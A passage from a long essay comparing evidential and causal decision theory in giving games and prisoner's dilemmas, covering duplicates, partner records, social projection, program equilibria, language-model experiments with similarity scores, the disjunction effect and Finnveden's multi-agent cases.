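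Sjölander proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises her own expected utility under an intervention, not the population's average. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be worse off. With correct estimates, everyone who follows CDT smokes, including the 30% who shouldn't, whereas everyone who follows personal decision theory chooses correctly. But a correct personal estimate here must identify exactly what each act would do for that person. The volunteer has no such estimate, because she is uncertain what her duplicate will do, and EDT and CDT disagree about how her own choice should affect that uncertainty.

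In Newcomb's problem, CDT need not do better than EDT, because the theory a person follows may affect the prediction directly. Sjölander finds that EDT does better if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a prediction that they will take both boxes by more than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. A policymaker could also help perfect duplicates by making them follow EDT. Each would then earn 2 in the giving game, rather than the 0 they would earn under CDT. A causal theorist can accept this and still advise the volunteer to defect, because the policymaker changes both players' choices, while the volunteer can change only her own.

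### Causal beliefs in the near-copy case

The volunteer has at least two relevant causal beliefs: that the machine gave her duplicate the memories and temperament that will shape both their decisions, and that neither of them can influence the other. The first is a large part of her evidence for a Δ of 0.9. A causal theorist can share both beliefs and agree that 0.9 is a reasonable value for Δ, but still defect because her cooperation wouldn't make her duplicate cooperate.

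A follower of EDT can use causal beliefs as evidence without making causation her standard for choosing. This answers the charge that EDT with well-founded credences is just CDT. It doesn't help anyone who hoped to avoid causal beliefs entirely. Vassend suggests that many early supporters of EDT hoped for this because they found causation metaphysically suspect.

Ahmed also argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* against the common view that causal knowledge is essential to decision-making. The player who can't see a lamp can't work out what to do from the record of 1,000 plays, which seems to be a problem for him. But she wouldn't need causal knowledge if she had a separate record of enough players who also chose without seeing a lamp. Their partners' choices would be correlated with theirs if the influence runs from players to partners, and uncorrelated if it runs the other way. But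 people rarely have a record that fits their situation so closely, so in practice they also have to rely on beliefs about what causes what.

Such beliefs can change what EDT recommends without changing what CDT recommends. Suppose the inventor tells the volunteer that he has arranged for a coin toss to determine her duplicate's choice. Her Δ falls from 0.9 to zero, and EDT now recommends that she defect. CDT recommends defecting whether or not she knows about the coin.

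## What another agent's record and similarity show

Most people know less about a partner than the volunteer does after the inventor tells her about the coin, but they may have played against him before or know something about how he thinks. Suppose a woman has played the giving game five times with the same man, and both cooperated every time. They are about to play a sixth and final round, again choosing separately, and she wants to know what Δ should be.

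She can't use the frequency gap R, because it is undefined when she has never defected. She has to ask why their choices have matched.

### Two explanations of the same record

Suppose she considers only two explanations. Either he follows the same procedure as she does, and so always makes the same choice, or he chooses independently of her and cooperates at a rate r. Let s be her credence in the first explanation, and assume that it is the same whether she supposes that she cooperates or that she defects. Then

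P(he cooperates | I cooperate) = s + (1 − s)r

P(he cooperates | I defect) = (1 − s)r

The difference is s, so **Δ = s**. The rate r drops out, although it affects how much she can learn from the five rounds. Given that she cooperated each time, a partner who follows her procedure was certain to do the same. An independent partner had a probability of r⁵ of cooperating five times running. By Bayes' theorem,

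new s = s / (s + (1 − s)r⁵)

Suppose she began with s = 0.1. If r is 0.5, an independent partner would produce this record about 3% of the time, and s rises to about 0.78. If r is 0.9, an independent partner would produce it 59% of the time, and s rises to about 0.16. The threshold for cooperating at the usual stakes is 1/3, so under EDT she should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

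If she cooperates, her credence that he will too is similar in both cases, at 89% in the first (r = 0.5) and 92% in the second (r = 0.9). If she defects, her credence that he will cooperate is 11% in the first case and 76% in the second. Cooperating is therefore worth more than defecting in the first case (1.67 against 0.33) but less in the second (1.75 against 2.27).

Other records lead to the following values of s, which are also her values of Δ.

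| Earlier rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Five joint cooperations | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Four joint cooperations, one joint defection | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Fifteen joint cooperations | over 0.99 | 0.35 |

With a generous partner, she needs fifteen joint cooperations to pass the threshold, but four joint cooperations and one joint defection are more than enough. An independent partner with r = 0.9 rarely defects, so his one defection would be unlikely to fall in the same round as hers. Similarly, a teacher who sees the same odd mistakes in two pupils' work can infer that they probably copied, while shared right answers may just mean that both studied.

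If she doesn't know r and considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, an independent partner has a 1/6 chance of cooperating five times in a row. In that case s rises to 0.4, which is just enough for cooperation.

The model assumes that people who share a procedure always match, so a single mismatch would prove that he doesn't follow hers. If they match only 95% of the time, Δ is 0.9s, and a mismatch is evidence against a shared procedure but not proof. Suppose she cooperated in some round and he did not. The odds of a shared procedure would fall to a tenth of their previous value if r is 0.5, but only to half if r is 0.9, because an independent partner who cooperates that often would seldom have defected either.

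The assumption that her act doesn't change s can also fail. After five cooperations, defecting would be out of character for her. If she supposes that she defects, she might conclude that some passing mood has led her away from the procedure they used to share. Write s₁ for her credence in a shared procedure if she cooperates and s₂ for her credence in it if she defects. Then

Δ = (1 − r)s₁ + r·s₂

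With r = 0.5, s₁ = 0.78 and s₂ = 0.2, Δ is 0.49, so she should still cooperate, though by a smaller margin. When r is 0.9, nearly all the weight falls on s₂, because she already expects a generous partner to cooperate, and the main question is whether he would defect along with her.

### Reciprocity, prediction and goodwill

The most familiar other explanation for five joint cooperations is that he has been responding to her earlier moves. Suppose he plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating her previous move. If there is a probability w of another round, she loses c by cooperating now and gains an expected wb in that round. Both EDT and CDT then recommend cooperating when w is above c/b, because her move in this round causes his move in the next.

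Fear of losing a partner's cooperation seems to account for much human generosity. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners were shuffled. Most of the language models in the comparison showed no such drop. One of them, Qwen, cooperated in every round under both conditions. For a partner like that, r is 1, and no number of joint cooperations would raise s.

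In a final round, the causal reason to cooperate disappears. A tit-for-tat partner copies her previous move, which she can no longer change, so her Δ is zero if she is sure he plays this way. But a tit-for-tat partner would have produced the same five cooperations as a partner who shares her procedure. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.1 in a shared procedure, 0.3 in tit for tat and 0.6 in independent choice with r = 0.5. After five joint cooperations, these credences become 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04. Her Δ is now 0.24, and she should defect, although the same record supported cooperation when she left out tit for tat.

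More rounds of joint cooperation would not help her tell a partner who uses her procedure from a tit-for-tat player. She would learn more from a round in which she had defected, because a partner with her procedure would have defected in that same round, while a tit-for-tat player would have defected in the next one.

He may also have been predicting her. *Translucent Players* (2016) models a player who thinks the other player might detect her intentions. If she switches from cooperating to defecting, he finds out with probability α and defects too. Otherwise he cooperates with probability β. Cooperating is therefore worth βb − c to her and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she should cooperate if and only if αβb > c. In this model Δ is αβ.

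The paper treats β as a summary of the player's past experience of cooperation. A good record raises β, but β can't go above 1, and at the usual stakes she still needs α to be more than 1/3 to justify cooperating. If α is zero, no record is good enough. If her decision gives her away before the other player chooses, her defection causes his, so a causal theorist would agree with EDT. If he instead predicted her choice last week from what he knew of her character, the dependence matters under EDT but not under CDT.

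She can look for evidence of α in his games with other people. Someone who cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, without seeing their choices first, is probably a good judge of character. If he did this with all sorts of people, she has less reason to think his choices match hers because the two of them are especially alike.

A third explanation is that he is kind. His goodwill towards her raises r but does not change Δ, so a woman who cares only about her own payoff should take his money and keep her own. Most people, though, would feel some goodwill in return. Let K be the value she places on a dollar for him compared with a dollar for herself. Ignoring Δ, she should then cooperate on either theory if K is above c/b.

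*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation depends less on altruism itself than on what players believe about each other's altruism and how well those beliefs withstand doubt. In the giving game, however, beliefs about a partner's altruism make no difference to a player whose K is fixed, because her gift costs her c and is worth Kb to her whatever he does. These beliefs matter if learning that he is kind makes her fonder of him, and they can matter in dilemmas where how much a player loses by cooperating depends on the other player's choice.

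These reasons can add up when none of them is sufficient alone. In a single round, Δ may come partly from similar reasoning and partly from his prediction of her. As a first approximation, she should cooperate when

similarity + prediction + goodwill > c/b

The threshold is 0.5 if the recipient gains twice what the giver gives up, and 1/3 at the usual stakes. If similarity contributes 0.2, prediction 0.1 and goodwill 0.1, the sum is 0.4, so she should cooperate at the usual stakes.

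The approximation is slightly too generous. If she cares about him, she should also count the c that he pays when her cooperation is evidence of his. The exact condition is

Δ + K > (c/b)(1 + KΔ)

The correction is small and matters only in close cases. If Δ and K are both 0.17, their sum is 0.34, which is above 1/3 but below the exact threshold of 0.343.

### Taking oneself as a sample

A player with no record of her partner still has one relevant observation, her own choice. People tend to expect others to choose as they do, which psychologists call social projection. Many psychologists used to regard it as an egocentric bias, but Robyn Dawes argued in 1990 that it can be rational. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) summarises his argument that a person who ignores a sample of one would have to ignore a sample of any size.

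The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a player thinks every rate of cooperation in the population is equally likely, and regards herself as a typical member. If she cooperates, her credence that the next person will cooperate should be 2/3, and if she defects, it should be 1/3. Her Δ is 1/3, which is exactly the threshold at the usual stakes, so EDT is indifferent. Now suppose that she has already watched n other people play. Her own choice is then one observation among many, and

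Δ = 1/(n + 3)

After a player has seen what ten people chose, Δ is about 0.08, however many of them cooperated. A record of the general public's choices therefore lowers this kind of Δ, whereas a record of repeated matches with one partner can raise the kind that comes from a shared procedure. The starting figure of 1/3 is also on the high side, because a player who already knows which way she leans has some of the evidence her choice would provide before she makes it.

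Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone proposed in 2012 that so many people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas because of projection. On their hypothesis, a player who expects others to do as she does sees herself as choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They accept that the actual choices of independent players are uncorrelated. R can be zero in a population while each member's Δ is positive, because none of them knows the rate at which the others cooperate.

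In experiments by Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone, a player in a prisoner's dilemma got a last-minute chance to switch after choosing. In one version, switching changed only her own choice, and in the other it reversed both players' choices. Most participants predicted that a cooperator would switch alone but refuse the joint switch, and that a defector would do the opposite. The researchers took these answers as unique support for projection.

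Critics pointed out that ordinary game theory predicts the same answers. For a cooperator in the giving game who is 80% confident that her partner has cooperated, staying put is worth 1.4, switching alone is worth 2.4, and the joint switch is worth 0.6. A causal theorist would refuse the joint switch too, because it would change her partner's choice. The answers suggest that cooperators expect cooperation, but they don't show that anyone cooperated because doing so would be evidence of their partner's cooperation.

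The wider dispute centres on this gap. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, notes that few people object to drawing conclusions from a choice one has already made. The controversy is over using those conclusions to make the choice. Critics say that this violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a person should prefer an act that is better whatever the facts turn out to be, and some call it magical thinking. Krueger and his colleagues reply that a cooperator needn't believe she influences anyone, only that her choice is diagnostic of other people's. This answers the charge of magical thinking, but it won't satisfy a causal theorist. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* likewise treats projection as a psychological mechanism that need not be rational.

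There is good evidence that people do project. A correlation between choices and expectations would be weak evidence by itself, because people who expect cooperation may cooperate in order to be fair. The 2016 paper avoids this problem by using the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person has to make a sacrifice for both. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so someone who expects the other to volunteer should hold back. Yet in studies with over 1,000 participants, Krueger and colleagues found that volunteers were more likely to expect the other person to volunteer. When the experimenters gave people an expectation, they did shift towards the opposite choice, though less than they should have.

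Closeness also mattered. In one of the studies, 250 students in Switzerland imagined that a volunteer would receive one electric shock and that both players would receive two if neither volunteered. When the other player was their closest friend or relative, 87% volunteered, compared with 68% for a superficial acquaintance. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Heuristic Trust* that people project more strongly onto others who are similar to them, so they expect more cooperation from similar people and cooperate more with them. A follower of EDT should also expect more cooperation from similar people and cooperate more with them, as long as the similarity is real.

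People do not always judge their similarity to others carefully. *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis* (Toma and Woltin, 2012) describes experiments in which participants projected their own traits onto a partner when they expected a joint task to succeed, but showed no projection when they expected it to fail. In another study, all the participants expected success, but they projected only if the experimenters credited it to the participants' own qualities. A player who feels that her partner is just like her should therefore ask whether she would still feel this if it were less convenient. Toma and Woltin add that she may learn from repeated meetings that he was never very similar to her.

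Projection also fails to predict behaviour in some games. Berger gave 434 students a choice between a low prize and a high one, and paid a randomly chosen member of whichever group was smaller. Someone who expects everybody to copy her exactly would do best to randomise, picking the low prize about three quarters of the time. Only 41% of students chose the low prize when the prizes were €50 and €60, and 25% when they were €20 and €100. This counts against projection as a general theory of choice. As Berger acknowledges, it counts less against projection in the prisoner's dilemma, because few students could work out the best mixture in two minutes, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma only needs to compare two outcomes.

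### Programs that observe their similarity

A chooser can sometimes inspect how her partner decides instead of inferring it from his past choices. If the partner were a program that she could read and run in her head, she would know its choice. Partial knowledge can still raise or lower Δ a lot. If she reads enough to see that the program cooperates unconditionally, her Δ is zero, however often it has cooperated before. If she sees that it will work through the problem by the same steps as she will, but she hasn't yet worked through them herself, her Δ is close to 1.

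*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that programs can cooperate with very little information about each other. Two players each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Before choosing, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. In the main example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if its number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each program.

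With one of the paper's payoff tables, this is the giving game with c = 1 and b = 3, plus 1 on every payoff. If both players set their thresholds at 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9 to defect a little, her program receives a gap of 0.1 plus noise and compares it with 0.9, so it defects 20% of the time, which raises her expected payoff by 0.2. But the other program compares the same gap with 1, so it defects 10% of the time, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.3. She loses overall, and the other player would too by making the same change. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

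A causal theorist can accept all of this. The number depends on the programs, so a player who submits a less cooperative program causes the other program to defect more often. Because the players can influence how similar their programs are, their cooperation doesn't depend on EDT. It still requires a trustworthy measurement and good choices by both players, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium. When the researchers started with random programs and let each learn the best response to the other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first practised cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

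The situation is different for an agent that is already playing and can't change what the other has observed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents that model themselves as part of the world they try to predict. Such an agent can use what it knows about its own policy to predict other agents that work in similar ways. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, this can justify cooperation, which EDT also justifies but classical game theory doesn't.

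### Language models with a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to information of this kind. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, collecting ten decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

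Six of the nine models then behaved roughly as a follower of EDT might. They always defected at a score of 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning, as a causal theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score.

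Some of the models' written reasoning closely fits the two-hypothesis model. These models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. Under these assumptions, s is the score, r is zero, and Δ equals the score. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. A score of 80% then gives a Δ of only 0.6, because the other player cooperates 80% of the time if the model cooperates and 20% of the time if it defects. Two models can therefore get different values of Δ from the same score, and the score alone doesn't determine which reading is right.

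Kundu and colleagues base a theory of equilibrium on the first reading. They ask whether a player could gain by changing strategy if the other player would make the same change with a probability equal to the score. At a score of zero, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. For exact copies, the only equilibrium is the strategy that is best when everyone follows it. In their prisoner's dilemma, any score above 1/2 makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. They present this mainly as a description of how the models behave, and note that a causal theorist would not accept it as advice.

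The models were much worse at judging whether a score was evidence of how the other agent would play. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of them which test the score came from. The tests included moral dilemmas, personality questions and, as a control, random coin tosses and die rolls. Matching coin tosses are no evidence of how two agents will play the prisoner's dilemma, so such a score should not change Δ. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised this, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

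Real measurements of similarity raised the same problem. When the researchers compared the models' answers on a very hard exam, the similarity scores were low and the models almost always defected against each other. When each model instead read another's answers and explanations and judged their similarity, the scores were much higher, although the models were no more alike, and the average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62. Both players were better off because both cooperated, but a shared willingness to cooperate at high scores doesn't make either choice depend on the other. If a model expects its partner to cooperate after any high score, regardless of what it does itself, the score has raised r but not s, and EDT recommends defecting.

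Ideally, a score would measure whether two agents will reach the same conclusion in the game at hand. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whose work Kundu and colleagues summarise, told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The study found that cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether both players were the same model. EDT makes the same distinction. Two copies of one model may reach different conclusions if their instructions differ, and two different models may reason alike.

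## Cooperation after seeing what the other agent did

Similarity gives a follower of EDT a reason to cooperate only while she doesn't know what the other agent has chosen. Suppose that the volunteer's duplicate has already decided, and that the inventor shows her its decision before she makes her own. If she sees that it cooperated, then

P(it cooperated | I cooperate, and I saw it cooperate) = 1

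P(it cooperated | I defect, and I saw it cooperate) = 1

so her Δ is 0. With c = 1 and b = 3, cooperating is now worth 2 and defecting 3. If she sees that it defected, cooperating is worth −1 and defecting 0. Under EDT she should defect in both cases, although her Δ was 0.9 a minute earlier and cooperating was then the better choice.

More evidence that the two are alike would not change this. The duplicate's cooperation may be a good reason to predict that she will cooperate too, but predicting her own act doesn't make it worth more. The prediction is also less reliable than before, because the duplicate chose without seeing anything, whereas she is choosing after seeing what it did. Earlier rounds can raise Δ because they are evidence about a choice she hasn't seen yet.

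If she gets only an unreliable report, Δ shrinks but stays above zero. Suppose a messenger who is right 90% of the time tells her what the duplicate chose, and the message doesn't make their reasoning any less similar. After a report of cooperation, her credence that the duplicate cooperated is 99.4% if she cooperates and 32.1% if she defects. Her Δ is 0.67, so she should still cooperate. If the messenger is right 99% of the time, her Δ is 0.16 and she should defect. The recommendation changes at an accuracy of a little over 97%.

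According to a comment under *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a follower of EDT playing someone like herself should defect if she knows he has defected, defect if she knows he has cooperated, and cooperate if she doesn't know. Since he must have done one or the other, this looks like a plain violation of the sure-thing principle. She can reply that the principle holds only when her act is no evidence about the facts in question. It doesn't hold for a student deciding whether to study, for example, because studying is evidence of passing. A causal theorist agrees about the student, because studying helps to cause a pass, but denies that not knowing the other player's choice exempts the follower of EDT from the principle.

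### Players who knew and players who didn't

Many people behave in this way, as the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 80 Princeton undergraduates each played 40 one-shot games. Six of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, and each came in three versions. In one version, the player chose without knowing the other player's move. In the other two, the experimenters told her that the other player had cooperated or had defected. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, they told her she had been picked at random for a "bonus group" that had access to the other player's choice. Players believed they faced a different student each time, and they got no feedback between games.

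Players defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other had defected and 84% of the time when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% of the time when they didn't know. The experiment produced 444 complete sets of three choices. In at least 18% of these sets, the same person must have cooperated in ignorance and defected on learning the other's move, whichever it was. (Cooperation in ignorance was at 37%, and the two informed versions can account for at most 16 and 3 points of that.)

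*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern again with 72 Chinese students, who each played 150 rounds against opponents that were in fact fictitious. The cooperation rates in the two experiments were as follows:

| What the player knew | Shafir and Tversky | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The other defected | 3% | 19.9% |
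| The other cooperated | 16% | 30.1% |
| Nothing | 37% | 35.9% |

*Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven prisoner's dilemma experiments, and the effect appeared in only four of them. In those four, players defected less often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whether the other player had cooperated or defected.

A follower of EDT could produce this pattern, but so could people with quite different reasons. Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know the other's move fail to think through each possibility, so they don't notice that defecting pays more either way. They also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their reasoning could affect someone else's while knowing that it can't. *Translucent Players* offers an ordinary causal explanation, in which a player who fears that her intentions show has a reason to cooperate,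 but only until the other player chooses. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) give the explanation closest to EDT in *Evidential equilibria*, where they argue that people often treat their own acts as evidence of what others will do.

We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right, but the payoffs make the evidential one less plausible for the newer experiment. With the average payoffs that Xin and colleagues used, a player who is equally confident of a match whichever option she picks would have to be about 80% confident before EDT favoured cooperating. That is a Δ of 0.6, which is hard to justify for an anonymous stranger. Some players may well have reasoned evidentially, but if so they probably overestimated how much their choices revealed. Players in both experiments also cooperated more with someone who had cooperated than with someone who had defected. Reciprocity is the obvious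 explanation for this difference, which Δ can't explain because it is zero in both cases.

A defection rate of 63% lies outside the range from 84% to 97%, which seems to violate the law of total probability, so some researchers have modeled it with the mathematics of quantum theory. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, trace the conflict to an unstated assumption that players who haven't heard the other's move are already certain of it. If players can be unsure, their choices when unsure need not be an average of their choices when certain. The volunteer, for example, cooperates when she is unsure but would defect if she were certain of either move. Nasu and Maruyama's model shows that the data are compatible with ordinary probability, but it can't explain why people cooperate, because it can reproduce any three defection rates strictly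 between 0 and 1.

### Helping someone whose choice is already known

With three agents, a follower of EDT can have a reason to help someone whose choice she has already seen. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, places Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Alice can send money to Carol, Carol to Bob, and Bob to Alice. Before choosing, each learns whether the person on the right paid. (To get things started, one player chosen at random receives a report that depends only on a coin toss.)

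Alice knows what Carol did, apart from the one-in-three chance that her report was the random one, so her own choice is little evidence about Carol's. But she doesn't know what Bob will do, and she thinks he reasons as she does, so paying Carol is evidence that Bob will pay Alice. At these stakes, she should pay if doing so raises her credence that Bob will pay by more than 10 percentage points. Carol's earlier choice has little bearing on this, and Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay even if Carol kept her money. Alice might then worry that Bob's position is no longer quite like hers, because he will have seen her pay.

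Another complication is that Bob sees Alice's choice. If he tends to imitate what he sees, her payment helps cause his, so a causal decision theorist might pay too. Finnveden excludes such effects from the other cases with a "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, Alice's choice doesn't change how likely she thinks Bob is to observe anything other than his own choice and its effects. The only remaining source of dependence between their choices is that the agents may be following similar procedures.

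Under this assumption, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons, one for each of the other two people. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends that person $3. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, with a Δ of 0.5, but not about Carol's. Likewise, Bob's choice is evidence only about Carol's, and Carol's only about Alice's. Finnveden calls this one-way "acausal influence", which here just means that one agent has a positive Δ for another.

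It might seem that Alice should help Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But if she pays Bob, that is evidence that he will pay the person he can influence, who is Carol, and Alice gains nothing from that. If she pays Carol, who can influence her, it is evidence that Bob will pay the person who can influence him, and that person is Alice. So

V(pay Bob) = −1

V(pay Carol) = 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5

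compared with 0 for pressing neither button. If all three reason like this, each pays $1 and receives $3. The result depends on Alice matching acts by the recipient's role. If her paying Carol were evidence only that Bob would pay Carol as well, she should keep her dollar.

Finnveden expects the result to hold for larger groups, provided that the influence eventually returns to where it started or runs along an infinite line. An agent has nothing to offer if nobody's choice is evidence about what it will do, and the agent at the end of a finite chain has no reason to cooperate.

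### Evidence worth buying

Alice may also be able to find out more about these connections before she pays. In Finnveden's next case, each agent has three further buttons, costing $0.10 each. One reveals whether Alice's Δ for Bob is really 1 or really 0, which she had thought equally likely. The others do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and for Carol's influence on Alice, and the three answers are independent. Each agent chooses a complete plan at the start. Alice's main options come out like this:

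| Alice's plan | Expected payment | Expected gain from Bob | Button | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol regardless | 1.00 | 1.50 | none | 0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If Alice pays only when she can influence Bob, she saves half of her payments. But if Bob follows the same plan, he will pay her only when he can influence Carol, so she also loses half of what she gained. If she instead pays only when Carol can influence her, the corresponding plan for Bob is to pay Alice only when she can influence him. She loses nothing by this, because when she can't influence Bob, her plan makes no difference to what she expects from him.

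Alice should therefore investigate who can influence her rather than whom she can influence. Finnveden finds this conclusion strange and limits it to cases that satisfy the "no prediction" assumption. The assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, for example, where a player would want to know whether the predictor is accurate.

The strangeness disappears when two agents are in the same position. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test will show whether their Δ is 0.5 or 0.1. If each is 80% confident that it is 0.5, paying without the test is worth 0.8 × $0.5 − 0.2 × $0.7 = $0.26. Paying only if the test shows 0.5 is worth $0.40 before the cost of the test, so each should be willing to spend up to $0.14 on it.

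Agents with different expectations about the test can also bet on their disagreement. If Alice thinks a good result is only 10% likely and Bob thinks it is 50% likely, they can both accept an arrangement in which she pays after a good result and he pays after a bad one. Before subtracting the cost of the test, this arrangement is worth 0.17 to Alice, compared with 0.05 if they both pay after a good result. Both arrangements are worth 0.25 to Bob. The extra value comes from the bet, and at least one of them has the odds wrong.

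A test of this kind doesn't reduce Δ on average. If a piece of evidence E is equally likely whichever act the chooser supposes, then

P(E) · Δ(given E) + P(not E) · Δ(given not E) = Δ

The volunteer might learn, for instance, whether her duplicate will reason as she does. Her Δ would rise to 1 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0 with probability 0.1, so its average would still be 0.9. The information is worth up to 0.1 to her, because one time in ten it would save her a payment of 1.

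The messenger's report violates the condition because the agent receiving it expects a report of cooperation with a probability of 86% if she cooperates and 14% if she defects. Her Δ then falls from 0.9 to 0.67 whichever report she receives. Finnveden warns of a related mistake. If Alice takes her own decision as given when she works out whether Carol can influence her, she will always conclude that Carol can't, because Carol's choice can't be evidence about a decision that is already fixed.

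### Paying not to know

Because some observations eliminate Δ, a follower of EDT will sometimes pay to avoid them. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them $1. If a player who follows EDT sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, and the predictor will very probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she pays not to see them, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it. With the usual sums, EDT recommends paying much more than $1 if necessary. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes either way, so she would pay nothing.

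In one version of the dilemma in Shafir and Tversky's study, players could pay to learn the other's move before choosing, according to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026). A selfish causal theorist has no use for this information, since she will defect anyway. A follower of EDT with a high Δ has a reason to refuse it even when it is free, provided that her looking and then defecting would be evidence that her partner defects too.

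Finnveden adds that learning too much about one's own position can also prevent a deal. Suppose two agents each have an even chance of becoming powerful, and both stand to gain if whichever one succeeds helps the other. Once they know who has succeeded, the powerful one has nothing to gain from helping. Each might therefore prefer not to find out before committing to help.

In these examples the agent avoids information because it would lead her to make a choice she now thinks is worse. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this awkward for EDT but defensible. Their main objection is a case in which no later choice depends on the information. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any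 later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he does the same thing every time he sees red.

John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His exact credence then depends on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, which is disputed. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that no two experiences are alike. John's credence in torture is then about 86.7% if he pays. EDT recommends paying, as long as he would pay a dollar for a risk of torture 3.3 percentage points lower.

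But paying doesn't reduce the risk, because the kidnappers torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. It only means that John sees more red lights, each of which is slightly less alarming. Knowing his own motives doesn't help him either, because the evidence depends on what he does when he sees red, not on why he does it. The example also works without memory loss. Isaacs and Levinstein note that John could instead have a twin, with both twins sure of making the same choices.

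This is a strong objection to ranking acts purely by how welcome they are as news, but a weaker one to cooperating with a duplicate. Pairs of duplicates who cooperate end up better off than pairs who defect, whereas twins who both pay the kidnappers just end up poorer. Someone in John's place could refuse to pay and still think the volunteer should cooperate, but she would need a reason other than EDT's formula for treating the two cases differently.

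### Choosing a successor

An agent who foresees that an observation will change her choice might try to fix the choice in advance. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* suggests that an EDT agent who could redesign herself would commit in advance to a policy for all such problems. It suggests that she might in effect become an updateless agent, who keeps to the policy that looked best before she made certain observations. Finnveden argues that she would become a different kind of agent.

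Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them, and each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. One program always defects. The other, which Finnveden calls updateless EDT, picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its owner's original credences. Alice is almost certain that two copies of updateless EDT would make the same choice. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose updateless EDT, and she doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about which program he will choose or what it will do.

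If Alice deploys updateless EDT, it will pay, because its paying is evidence that Bob's program also pays if the two are of the same kind. Alice's program calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and not paying is worth about 0. But Alice herself is about 50% confident that Bob's program will pay whichever program she deploys, so she expects 5 from the defecting program and 4 from updateless EDT, and she deploys the defecting one.

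The programs are highly correlated with each other, but Alice isn't correlated with either Bob or his program, and her choice depends on her own correlations. If she thought that deploying a cooperative program was evidence that Bob would deploy one, and her Δ for this was more than 0.1, she would deploy a cooperative one. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help the agents with whom the original was correlated when it chose the successor, regardless of the successor's own correlations. Such a successor would have no reason to stop helping Bob merely because its own Δ for him had dropped to zero.

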